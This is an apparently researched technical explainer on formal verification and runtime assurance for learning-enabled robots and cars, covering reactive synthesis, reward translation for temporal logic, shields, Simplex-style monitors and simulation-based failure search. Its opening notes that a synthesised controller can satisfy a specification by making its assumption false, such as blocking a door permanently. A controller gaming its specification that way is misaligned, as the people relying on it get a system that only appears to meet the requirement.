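Here G F means "again and again, forever". A hospital robot might have to keep visiting every ward, provided that every door on its route keeps reopening. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed in 2006 that an algorithm can solve these games in time polynomial in the number of states, although each extra yes-or-no signal doubles that number. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas used the fragment to generate robot controllers that respond to sensor readings. The synthesised strategy picks the next room, and conventional controllers drive the robot there. A known weakness is that a strategy can also win by making an assumption false. If the hospital robot can block a door permanently, it can satisfy the specification that way without continuing to visit the wards.

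### A reasoning model as the synthesiser

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) replaces the game-solving algorithm with a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. The model receives the formal specification and writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. A model checker then examines all possible executions of the circuit. Whenever a circuit fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which the reasoning model uses to repair the circuit. If the reasoning model classifies the specification as unrealizable, it writes a circuit for the environment instead, and the model checker verifies that this circuit prevents every possible system from satisfying the specification.

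The researchers used all 1,586 problems from one track of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. In one problem, a circuit monitors 27 clients and may switch on its output only after every client has sent a signal since the output was last on.

| Synthesiser | Solved at the first attempt | Solved after up to two repairs |
|---|---|---|
| SemML (dedicated tool) | 1,295 | – |
| ltlsynt (dedicated tool, competition winner) | 1,297 | – |
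| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,467 |

With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123. The comparison doesn't control for computing power. The dedicated tools had 60 minutes and 160 gigabytes of memory per problem, while GPT-5.5 took about four minutes on a hard problem but ran on its provider's hardware. The problems are also public, so although the researchers removed names and comments from the specifications, the models' training data may still have included similar circuits. The score may therefore overstate how well the models would do on new problems, but this doesn't affect the correctness of any circuit that the model checker accepted.

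Some problems remained open only because the model checker ran out of time. The researchers also asked for circuits that work for any number of clients, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. Gemini produced acceptable circuits for about 38 of 57 such specifications. The model checker could verify them only for particular numbers of clients, so these results do not prove that the circuits work for every number.

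In the last experiment, the models started from plain English. The researchers wrote descriptions of 57 hard problems. Even when given the formulas, the best dedicated tools could solve only 19 of these problems. Gemini translated each description into a formal specification and then wrote a circuit. In 30 cases, the circuit provably satisfied the formula that a person had written for the same problem. When Gemini skipped the translation, the average rose slightly, to 31.7.

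An engineer who starts from English has only the model's translation to check against, not a human-written formula. On average, 33.7 circuits satisfied the translated specification, and 25.7 of these also provably satisfied the human-written one. For about one verified circuit in four, the proof therefore may not have covered the intended requirement. About nine of the translations were provably equivalent to the human-written formula and about nine were provably different. Another 13 had syntax errors, and the equivalence check ran out of time on the remaining 26.

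### From a formula to a reward

A circuit's possible inputs are known in advance, but the behavior of a robot or a car also depends on chance, which engineers usually model with a Markov decision process. This process consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. If P is known, standard algorithms can compute a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying a temporal formula.

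Reinforcement learning is used when P is unknown. The learner tries actions, observes the next state and a numerical reward after each one, and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. A reward t steps in the future usually counts for only γᵗ times its value, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

To use such a learner with a formula, one has to turn the formula into rewards. Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a goal and never enter a hazard, which is F goal ∧ G ¬hazard. The usual recipe has four steps:

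1. Translate the formula into an automaton that tracks progress. Three states are enough here: "on the way", "arrived" (the robot has visited the goal and never the hazard) and "failed". Once in "failed", the automaton stays there.
2. Form the product of the automaton and the environment. Each state of the product is a pair, such as (corridor, on the way) or (corridor, arrived). The learner doesn't need P for this, because it can update the automaton after every observed move.
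3. Pay a reward of 1 for every step in "arrived" and 0 for every other step, and use the long-run average as the objective.
4. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the product.

A run that satisfies the formula has a long-run average reward of 1, because the finitely many steps before arrival do not affect the average. Any other run has an average of 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability that the policy satisfies the formula.

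### What goes wrong with simpler rewards

A more common reward is +1 for arriving and −1 for entering the hazard, with γ = 0.95. Suppose the safe route takes 30 steps, while a shortcut takes 10 but has a 5% chance of entering the hazard after five steps. The safe route has an expected discounted return of 0.95³⁰, or 0.21. The shortcut's is 0.95 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.77, or 0.53, so the learner takes the shortcut even though the safe route is certain to satisfy the formula.

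A penalty above 9.2 would fix this. But if the shortcut's risk were 0.5%, the penalty would have to exceed 98, and the learner doesn't know the risk in advance. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that, even for "reach the goal" alone, there are environments in which no discounted reward gives the right optimal policy for every possible P. This remains true if the reward can depend on the entire past.

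Rewards without memory fail for a different reason. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then drives on forever has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, because both repeat the same move from some point on. A reward machine, a small automaton whose rewards depend on its own state, solves this by counting the visits and giving a reward of 1 per step as long as the count is one.

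Requirements that something happen repeatedly are harder still. Suppose a robot must keep returning to a charging point forever and earns 1 per visit. One route leads with 90% probability to a place where it can charge at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. A second route always leads to a loop that passes a charger every hundredth step. The first route earns 0.9 per step on average and the second 0.01, so maximizing the average reward selects the first, although only the second is certain to satisfy the requirement. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine can avoid this problem in every environment if its only inputs are labels such as "charging". They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that it can, for every formula in linear temporal logic and without knowing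 P. Its machine gives a run a long-run average reward of 1 only if the run settles into one of a chosen set of minimal loops that satisfy the formula, so how often the loop passes a charger makes no difference.

### Why finitely many samples aren't enough

A correct reward defines what the learner should optimise, but developers also need to know when it has learned enough. The standard guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For any ε and δ, the learner must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown P.

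Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that such a learner exists for a formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether an execution satisfies the formula. "The light stays on for two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the hazard" don't.

A small example contains the main idea of the proof. A robot stands at a locked door with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other jams the lock forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The best policy is to keep pressing the right button, which eventually opens the door with probability 1, however small p is. But after N presses, the chance that the learner has seen neither event is (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case it can only guess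 between the buttons. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, that is 1,609 presses if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough. The same argument applies to the requirement never to jam the lock.

Alur and colleagues independently announced the result for requirements to reach a goal or avoid a hazard. The braking car's requirement, G (d > 5), is to avoid a hazard. Under the theorem, a learner may still find a safe braking policy, but no amount of driving fixed in advance can guarantee that it has found one if nothing else is known about the environment.

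Existing algorithms behave as the theorem predicts. Yang and colleagues tested several, including one that Sadigh, a co-author of the verified AI white paper, published with others in 2014. In the example with two actions, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

### Four ways to weaken the problem

Each of the following changes drops one of the theorem's conditions:

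| Change | What the developer has to supply | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded horizon | A deadline for the requirement | Near-optimal after finitely many samples, up to the deadline |
| Known minimum probability | A lower limit on every non-zero transition probability | Near-optimal after finitely many samples, with more needed for a lower limit |
| Discounting | A discount factor | Near-optimal for the discounted reward, which may favour the wrong policy |
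| Average-reward translation | A suitable reward machine | Optimal in the limit, after an unknown number of samples |

A deadline makes the door problem easy, but a near-optimal policy may still almost never open the door. If the robot has only 100 presses and p is one in a million, even the best policy opens it with a probability of 0.01%. A learner that picks the wrong button does almost as well, so it still counts as near-optimal.

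If the developers know that p is at least 1%, 161 presses are enough for 90% confidence. They could plausibly know this for a machine with a tested failure rate. On a road, the dangerous events are often the rarest, and nobody can state a lower limit on the probability of every one.

Discounting is equivalent to assuming that the world may end after any step. With γ = 0.95, the chance is 5% per step, so the world lasts 20 steps on average. For a car that makes 20 decisions a second, that is one second. Raising γ lengthens the horizon, and the average-reward approach is the limit as γ approaches 1. The 2024 paper's algorithm solves a series of discounted problems and provably converges to an optimal policy, but developers can't tell from its output how close it is to optimal.

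Yang and colleagues also describe a best-effort approach, in which the algorithm returns a policy and the best ε it can prove. In a bad case, ε is 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Shields

A learner also has to try actions to find out which are dangerous, so even one that converges to a safe policy may crash many times first. A shield blocks unsafe actions during and after learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, *Communications of the ACM*, 2025) describes two ways of installing one. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the learner's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

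The engineer computes the shield in advance by solving a game against the environment, as in reactive synthesis. The algorithm, like the one that generated TaxiNet's assumption, works backwards from the unsafe states. In each round, it marks more states from which the environment can force a violation. This takes time proportional to the size of the game. The shield then allows an action only if every possible response from the environment leads to a state that is neither unsafe nor marked. For continuous control, the barrier certificates of the previous section similarly define a safe set.

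A coarse model of the braking car shows the calculation. The car is d cells from an obstacle and moves at 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step it can hold its speed or brake, which lowers its speed by one before it moves. The road may be slippery, so the environment can make a moving car slide one extra cell in any step. A state with d ≤ 0 is a crash.

At speed 2, braking moves the car one or two cells, so the algorithm marks distances 1 and 2 as dangerous. At speed 3, braking moves it two or three cells. Distances 1 to 3 are dangerous because the car may crash at once. In the next round, the algorithm adds distances 4 and 5, from which the car may arrive at speed 2 with only two cells left. After that it finds nothing new, and the shield is complete:

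| Speed | Braking allowed from | Holding speed allowed from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
| 2 | d = 3 | d = 6 |
| 3 | d = 6 | d = 10 |

At speed 3 and distance 8, the shield forces the car to brake. At distance 12, it lets the learner choose, so the learner can pursue comfort or speed depending on its rewards. If the car starts at speed 3 and distance 5, no shield can guarantee its safety.

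This shield needs only a list of what can happen, not the probabilities. The same is true at the locked door. If a model records which button can jam the lock, the shield blocks that button, and the robot is safe from the first press, however small p is. The shield supplies the knowledge that the learner in the impossibility proof lacks.

Guarding against every possible event can leave the agent with no permitted action at all. A probabilistic shield therefore accepts some risk. Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It is 1 for unsafe states, 0 for all other states when h = 0, and otherwise

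x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The shield allows an action if the expected value of x after it is at most a chosen limit ε.

This limit applies to each decision separately, so the risks can add up. In one of the article's examples, a risky action has a 10% chance of causing an accident, a safe action is always available, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose the safe action afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action four times has a 34% chance of an accident. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) describes a newer method that adds information to each state and gives a strict guarantee for training and testing, if the safety-relevant part of P is known.

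Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate both kinds of shield on a simulated delivery drone that moves on a grid. In the first experiment, the drone has to avoid buildings and a second drone, which the shield's model treats as trying to collide with it. Over five training runs, the shielded learner never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner took. The unshielded learner eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

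In the second experiment, wind has a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course at each step, and the shield looks 20 steps ahead. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap where it risked hitting a building. With ε at 3% or 5%, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them, and it learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield. With ε = 0, it flew all the way round the buildings and earned less reward. These are toy problems, although the article reports that the best methods can handle models with billions of states. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to the continuous states and actions that real robots require.

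A shield guarantees safety only if its model includes every safety-relevant response of the environment. A probabilistic shield also needs the probabilities of those responses, or bounds on them. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination. If the car can slide two extra cells in a step and the model allows only one, the table above is wrong. If the system still reaches a state outside the safe set, it needs a fallback such as braking or landing.

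The shield also needs the current state. In the braking car, the distance d comes from the detector. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the shield treats the road as clear and lets the car hold its speed. As with the reversed perception contracts, a more conservative shield could restrict the car to actions that are safe in every state compatible with the observation, but engineers would first have to establish which distances are possible when the detector finds nothing in the image.

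## What protects the system when its design-time assumptions fail?

Shields, like the proofs in the earlier sections, protect a car only against what their model of the environment includes, and no model of an open road is complete. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, sorts the gaps by how much the designers know. They may have the right equations but not the values in them, such as the friction of a wet road, which measurements can narrow down. They may know that another car is there but not how it will move. Or they may not know which objects are there, and nobody can list in advance everything a car might meet, such as a mattress, a horse or an overturned trailer. The verified AI programme therefore supplements design-time proof with software that checks the proof's assumptions during operation, and a fallback for when they fail.

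### The assumptions behind published guarantees

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys the assumptions in 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 are about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance. The researchers searched by keyword, kept papers with explicit guarantees, and dropped those too similar to papers they already had. They left out research on security, real-time scheduling and human interaction. From the remaining papers, they extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand.

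An assumption, in their definition, connects a theorem about a model to a real system:

(the model has the property) and (the assumption holds) ⇒ (the real system has the property)

They sorted the assumptions into four categories. The shares below are out of 637 labels, since one assumption could have several. The examples apply the categories to the braking car.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
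| Modelling | 53.8% | The car slows at a constant rate while braking |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The obstacle ahead is stationary |
| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes deliver at least 6 metres per second squared |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | The measured distance is within 1 metre of the true one |

The survey has no figure for how often researchers left an assumption unstated or unchecked, so its evidence of gaps is indirect. Safety is the most common guarantee, at 27%, but assumptions about sensing and perception seldom accompany it, even though a car can clearly become unsafe by missing an obstacle. Explicit assumptions about neural networks are also rare. The gaps may be smaller than they look, because the survey may have counted some sensing assumptions under its broad label for properties of a model, and researchers may have left others out of their papers because of page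 limits.

One paper in the survey makes the precise sensing assumption that the system loses at most k of any m consecutive measurements. A car can check this while driving because it can detect when a measurement fails to arrive, but it can't use the same method to count the pedestrians its detector misses.

### Introspective environment modelling

Seshia proposes deriving the assumptions from the system instead of trying to model the whole world. The designer supplies the system S, a model of the readings its sensors can produce, and a requirement Φ. An algorithm then looks for an assumption Ψ such that S satisfies

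Ψ ⇒ Φ

in every environment consistent with the sensor model. S must be able to check Ψ from its own readings and state, ideally with a fixed amount of time and memory. Ψ must also fail well before Φ does, so that S has time to react.

In Seshia's example, a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second past a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. The car can't check that it will never hit anything, because it can't detect objects beyond the range of its sensors. Seshia therefore requires only that the car avoid, for the next few seconds, every object its laser scanner detects. This is adequate only if the scanner detects everything the car could hit in that time.

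In one example, a self-driving car needs 40 metres and 2 seconds to stop. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars are 2 metres wide, so the gap between cars in neighbouring lanes is 1 metre. The resulting assumption is that the nearest slow car moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the next one at less than 0.5 metres per second. The assumption doesn't restrict cars more than 40 metres ahead. The self-driving car rechecks the assumption every few milliseconds.

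Such assumptions are easy to get wrong when derived by hand. At constant deceleration, a car that stops from 20 metres per second in 2 seconds covers only 20 metres. Covering 40 metres takes 4 seconds, and in that time the second slow car could cross the gap at just 0.25 metres per second. Seshia calls the manual reasoning tedious and wants algorithms to do it.

He and his colleagues had built such an algorithm for small discrete models. It starts from a GR(1) specification that no controller can satisfy and builds a graph of all the ways the environment can force a violation. If the environment never makes certain moves in this graph, it can't reach a violation, so ruling out those moves gives an assumption. Among the sets of such moves that lie at least T steps before any violation, the algorithm chooses the one with the lowest weight, which reflects the penalty for handing control to the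 driver.

The algorithm was tested on a car that has to keep another car in view while a third can cut in between them. With T = 1, it ruled out three combinations of moves by the other two cars. If one of these occurs, the car alerts its driver at least one step before it could lose sight of the car it is following. Seshia notes that the graph becomes too large for bigger problems, that the method needs a road divided into cells, and that the sensor model is highly simplified.

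### Weak, monitorable and understandable assumptions

An assumption should be as weak as possible, because the car has to leave normal operation whenever the assumption fails. The 2017 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* also says that the system should be able to monitor the assumption efficiently and a human operator should be able to understand it, and that designers may have to accept a stronger assumption to meet these requirements. In the lane example, the weakest assumption permits every manoeuvre that doesn't end in a collision, even when a driver pulls out quickly and accelerates away. No sensor can detect in advance that this driver will accelerate. The car can monitor a limit on sideways speed, but that limit also rules out the harmless manoeuvre. The assumption that nobody is changing lane is easier to explain to a passenger, but it is even stronger.

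There may not be a single weakest assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes a game in which the system can win if the environment gives up either of two moves, so there are two equally small assumptions. Similarly, a car might be safe as long as the car ahead doesn't brake hard, or as long as the next lane stays free to swerve into. The designer has to choose which assumption to monitor.

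*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that learns assumptions and lets engineers choose between soundness and informativeness. An assumption that is never true is perfectly sound, because no execution can satisfy it and still violate the requirement, but it is useless. On an industrial model, the learned assumptions were close enough to the ones engineers had written by hand to be useful in practice.

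An assumption that is too strong also causes unnecessary alarms. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) limits them with a theorem that bounds the chance that the system stays safe when the assumption has failed. The bound is e₁ + e₂, where e₁ depends on the model and e₂ on the assumption. If e₁ is 0.05 and e₂ is 0.15, at least 80% of violations of the assumption involve a real safety failure, so a correct alarm is usually worth acting on. The paper also splits an assumption that no single monitor can check into parts that separate monitors can check.

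### The Simplex architecture and its switching rule

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, specifies what happens after an alarm. A decision module switches between an advanced controller, which performs well but is unverified, and a simpler fallback controller, which is verified. Engineers have used Simplex in avionics and robotics.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a programming framework for robots built around this architecture. The programmer supplies the advanced controller, the fallback controller and the safety requirement, and a compiler generates the decision module. Every Δ seconds, the module computes which states the robot could reach in the next 2Δ seconds under any commands the advanced controller might issue. If the fallback could no longer keep the robot safe from one of those states, the fallback takes over.

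For the braking car, suppose that the fallback is full braking at 6 metres per second squared, the obstacle is fixed, and the module decides every 0.1 seconds. From 20 metres per second, the car needs 20²/12 = 33.3 metres to stop. In two decision periods it travels another 4 metres. The fallback must therefore take over when

d ≤ v²/12 + 0.2v = 33.3 + 4 = 37.3 metres

The module allows for two periods because the car may be just outside the threshold at one decision, and the fallback may need another period to act. At 37.4 metres, the module leaves the network in control. At the next decision, at 35.4 metres, it switches to the fallback. In the worst case, the brakes take effect at 33.4 metres, and the car stops less than 10 centimetres from the obstacle. With an allowance of only one period, the brakes could take effect as late as 31.4 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at 4.8 metres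 per second.

This calculation assumes the car holds a steady speed before braking. If the network can also accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, then in the worst case the car is moving faster and is closer to the obstacle after two periods, so the threshold rises to 39.4 metres. Keeping the 5-metre distance from the original requirement adds another 5 metres.

Desai and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the fallback can keep it safe indefinitely from every state in the safe set, and if both controllers and the decision module run at least once per period. The proof needs no information about the advanced controller except the range of its commands, so that controller can be a neural network of any size. Engineers need correct-by-construction methods only for the fallback, which the researchers generated with an existing synthesis tool. SOTER returns control to the advanced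 controller once the robot reaches a state from which any commands would be safe for two periods.

### SOTER's experiments

The main test of SOTER used a drone patrolling a simulated city. The obstacles were fixed and known in advance, there was no wind, and the researchers assumed that the drone's estimates of its position were accurate. On one route, the drone took 10 seconds with only the advanced controller, which sometimes led to collisions, and 24 seconds with only the fallback. With SOTER switching between them, it took 14 seconds.

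In a longer simulated test, the drone flew about 1,505 kilometres in 104 hours, with the advanced controllers in control more than 96% of the time. The fallback took over and prevented a potential failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. If the crashes are separate from the 109 prevented failures, as the paper's definition suggests, the protection failed in almost a quarter of the dangerous situations.

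In every crash, the decision module switched in time but the operating system ran the fallback too late, which violated the theorem's timing assumption. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they left that for future work. They also flew SOTER on a real drone, though these figures all come from simulation. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) moved the framework to the widely used Robot Operating System and reported that it kept a simulated team of surveillance robots safe despite untrusted components.

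### The cost of switching early

The drone's 14-second route was 40% slower than the unsafe one, and a car that brakes for harmless situations annoys its passengers and may be hit from behind. Much of the severity of these drawbacks depends on the decision period, the time between the module's decisions. If the braking car's module decided every half-second instead of every tenth of a second, the threshold at 20 metres per second would rise from 37.3 to 53.3 metres. A shorter period reduces the drawbacks but can make the system switch back and forth more often. Desai and colleagues leave the choice of period to the programmer.

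Designers can also make the worst case less severe by restricting the advanced controller. If a line of conventional code stops the network from accelerating near an obstacle, the threshold falls from 39.4 metres back to 37.3.

A gentler option is to give advice before a switch becomes necessary. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) defines a program that recommends the best next actions at every step and adjusts its advice if the controller or driver does something else. It can also handle requirements that something eventually happens, which shields can't enforce. For most of the objectives studied, each recommendation takes constant time. The results are theoretical, and the recommendations guarantee nothing if the controller ignores them.

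### Systems without a safe fallback

SOTER's theorem requires a fallback that keeps the system safe indefinitely. A car can usually stop, although a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is itself a hazard, and a drone in the air can't simply switch off its motors.

One safeguard is to switch to a fallback while it can still keep the system safe. SOTER's battery module subtracts from a drone's current charge the most that any commands could use in two periods. If the result is less than the charge needed to land from the drone's maximum height, the fallback abandons the mission and lands the drone. The advanced controller regains control only when the battery is more than 85% full.

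Another option is to hand control to a person, as in Seshia's car-following example, but this takes much more warning. At 20 metres per second, a driver with a two-second reaction time travels 40 metres before braking. With braking distance added, the alarm has to come at least 73.3 metres from the obstacle.

If neither is possible, Seshia suggests a degraded mode that guarantees less. When an obstacle first appears 30 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time, but braking fully at once reduces the impact speed from 20 to 6.3 metres per second.

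### Can the monitor trust its measurements?

The decision module, like a shield, gets the distance d from the detector, so it leaves the network in control when the detector misses a pedestrian. SOTER rules out this problem by assuming that state estimates are accurate.

If the detector reports the obstacle but misjudges its distance, a statistical margin can help. Zheng and colleagues, whose 2026 proposal includes a Simplex layer, suggest writing calibrated error bounds into the contracts between perception and the rest of the system. The usual method is conformal prediction. Engineers collect n errors from recorded drives, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α) as the bound. A new error from the same distribution exceeds this bound with probability at most α. With 999 errors and α = 1%, the bound is the 990th error. If that is 3 metres, the fallback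 takes over at an estimated distance of 40.3 metres instead of 37.3.

At ten decisions a second, however, a 1% chance allows an average of six excessive errors a minute. In their survey, Li and colleagues also point out that conformal monitors lose their guarantee when operating data differ from the calibration data. An object that nobody modelled is likely to cause such a difference. A monitor learned from simulations has a similar weakness, because its training data contain only what the simulator can generate. Seshia (2021) presents a case study of this approach in a flight simulator.

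The monitor can also raise an alarm when the perception system outputs "unknown", but it will miss errors this way because a network may be confident and wrong. Alternatively, it can check whether a sequence of estimates is safe to act on. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for the taxiing aeroplane, but their monitor would almost certainly stop the aeroplane eventually.

Seshia's own reply is to model the sensors realistically, which he considers easier than modelling environments because there are far fewer types of sensor. This is plausible for a radar, whose errors engineers can measure and describe with a few numbers. For the braking car's camera, the model would also have to cover the detector, whose errors depend on the scene, so engineers would still have to model the environment.

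The most convincing answer is to give the decision module an independent sensor that can detect objects without recognising them. At 20 metres per second, a radar that reliably detects any solid object within 37.3 metres is enough for the rule, whatever the detector misses. The radar on Dreossi and colleagues' car has a range of only 30 metres, so with the brakes and decision period assumed here, the rule can protect the car up to about 17.8 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. Below that speed, the camera only makes braking earlier and smoother, but at higher speeds the car's safety depends on the detector again.

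## What have the tools found on real systems?

How dangerous a detector's errors are depends on the scenes in which they occur, and engineers can search for dangerous scenes in simulation before a car reaches the road. The verified AI programme has produced two open-source tools for this. Scenic is a language for describing scenes, and VerifAI searches those scenes for violations of a specification. The best-documented studies date from 2018 to 2020, so their networks are now old.

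### Describing a scene in Scenic

If a program puts a dozen cars at random positions and angles on a map, some will face sideways and others will overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a language in which engineers can state what a realistic scene looks like and have the rest chosen at random. A program in this language defines a probability distribution over scenes.

For the braking car, a few lines of Scenic put the car at a random point on a road, facing along it. Another car is 20 to 40 metres ahead, up to 10 metres to either side, and within 5 degrees of the direction of the road. Each time the program runs, Scenic samples both cars' positions and the second car's heading. It can also sample the weather, the time of day or the colour of a car, if the simulator can vary them. The simulator then produces the camera pictures.

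A Scenic program can also describe behaviour, such as a badly parked car that pulls out as the other car approaches. Engineers can write a very general scenario or start from one known failure and vary it slightly. In the verification problem, the program is part of the environment model E, and its probabilities are written out so others can criticise them.

### Searching with VerifAI

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes the search for failures. The engineer supplies an environment model, a specification, usually in a temporal logic, and a system that runs in a simulator. A sampler picks a scene, the simulator runs it, and a monitor computes the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the specification. VerifAI records the features of each failing scene in an "error table", where engineers can look for common causes.

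Some samplers choose scenes without using earlier results. One picks them at random, and another uses a Halton sequence, which spreads its points more evenly. Active samplers use the margins of earlier runs to search for failures. The cross-entropy sampler, for example, keeps raising the probability of the kinds of scene that gave low margins.

In one test, a simulated car had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones in front of a broken-down car. VerifAI varied the positions, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. The neural network missed the orange cones when the car behind them was also orange, so the moving car changed lanes too late and crashed. This failure could happen on a real road, and an engineer would be unlikely to have found it by changing individual pixels.

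### Counterexamples as training data

Such failures can be used as training data. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tried this with squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around the cars in a picture. The study used only pictures, with no closed loop. A program pasted one to three cars, chosen from 36 models, onto one of 35 road backgrounds. It varied the cars' positions and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Since the program placed the cars, it could also supply the correct boxes.

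The specification required precision and recall of at least 75% on each picture. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that the network finds.

After training on 1,500 generated pictures, the detector averaged about 98% on both measures on 750 test pictures. Random sampling still found 103 violations in 10,000 attempts. The researchers collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four samplers, added half of each batch to the training data, and kept the other half for testing. The table shows the results on a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four samplers.

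| Change to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred pictures | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling, kept a minimum distance apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples from the Halton sequence | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |

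Counterexamples clearly helped more than the standard technique of altering existing pictures. But the experiment had no control that trained the detector on 750 new pictures chosen regardless of whether it got them wrong, so some of the improvement may have come simply from adding new pictures.

The error table made the search more efficient. The cars that appeared most often in failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, all with unusual designs. When the researchers restricted the sampler to features identified from the table, it found 329 violations in 10,000 attempts instead of 103. Training on 250 of these counterexamples gave a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 88.1% on the mixed test set, about as good as training on 750 random counterexamples.

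The researchers then repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. Collecting counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They call this growing effort an informal measure of increasing assurance. It is a weak measure, because the best detector after two rounds had a precision of 99.0% on the ordinary test pictures, but the third search still produced a set on which its precision was 53%. A detector that trains on the same 35 backgrounds in every round may also be learning patterns specific to the picture generator. The researchers left real photographs for future work.

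### The redesign of TaxiNet

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested a whole system in closed loop. The system used TaxiNet, the taxiing network that Păsăreanu and colleagues later analysed, which receives pictures from a camera on the aeroplane's wing. Boeing gave them the network without telling them which pictures it had been trained on, so they didn't know where to expect gaps.

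Boeing's requirement was that the aeroplane always stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. To test more situations, the researchers let it start up to 8 metres away and weakened the requirement to

F[0,10] G (|distance from the centre line| ≤ 1.5)

The aeroplane had to come within 1.5 metres of the runway centreline during the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run. A Scenic program sampled the aeroplane's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and the flight simulator X-Plane simulated each run.

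In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aeroplane left the runway. Plotting the margin against each sampled feature showed that TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off at a point about 1,450 metres down the runway, where a crossing runway hides the markings.

In a third pattern, which was harder to explain, performance fluctuated irregularly on clear afternoons even though the pictures were bright. The researchers noticed that the aeroplane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it, and suspected that it caused the network's errors. They wrote a new scenario without clouds, varied only the time of day, and ran it with and without shadows. The fluctuations disappeared when the shadows were removed. They also reran the counterexamples with the true position in place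 of the network's estimate. The system then met the requirement every time, so the fault was in the network rather than the controller.

They trained new versions on the same number of pictures as the original:

| Training pictures | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, sampled at random from the test scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
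| New set, sampled with the Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set with extra pictures from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centre line there. It also did worse than the other new versions on the rest of the runway.

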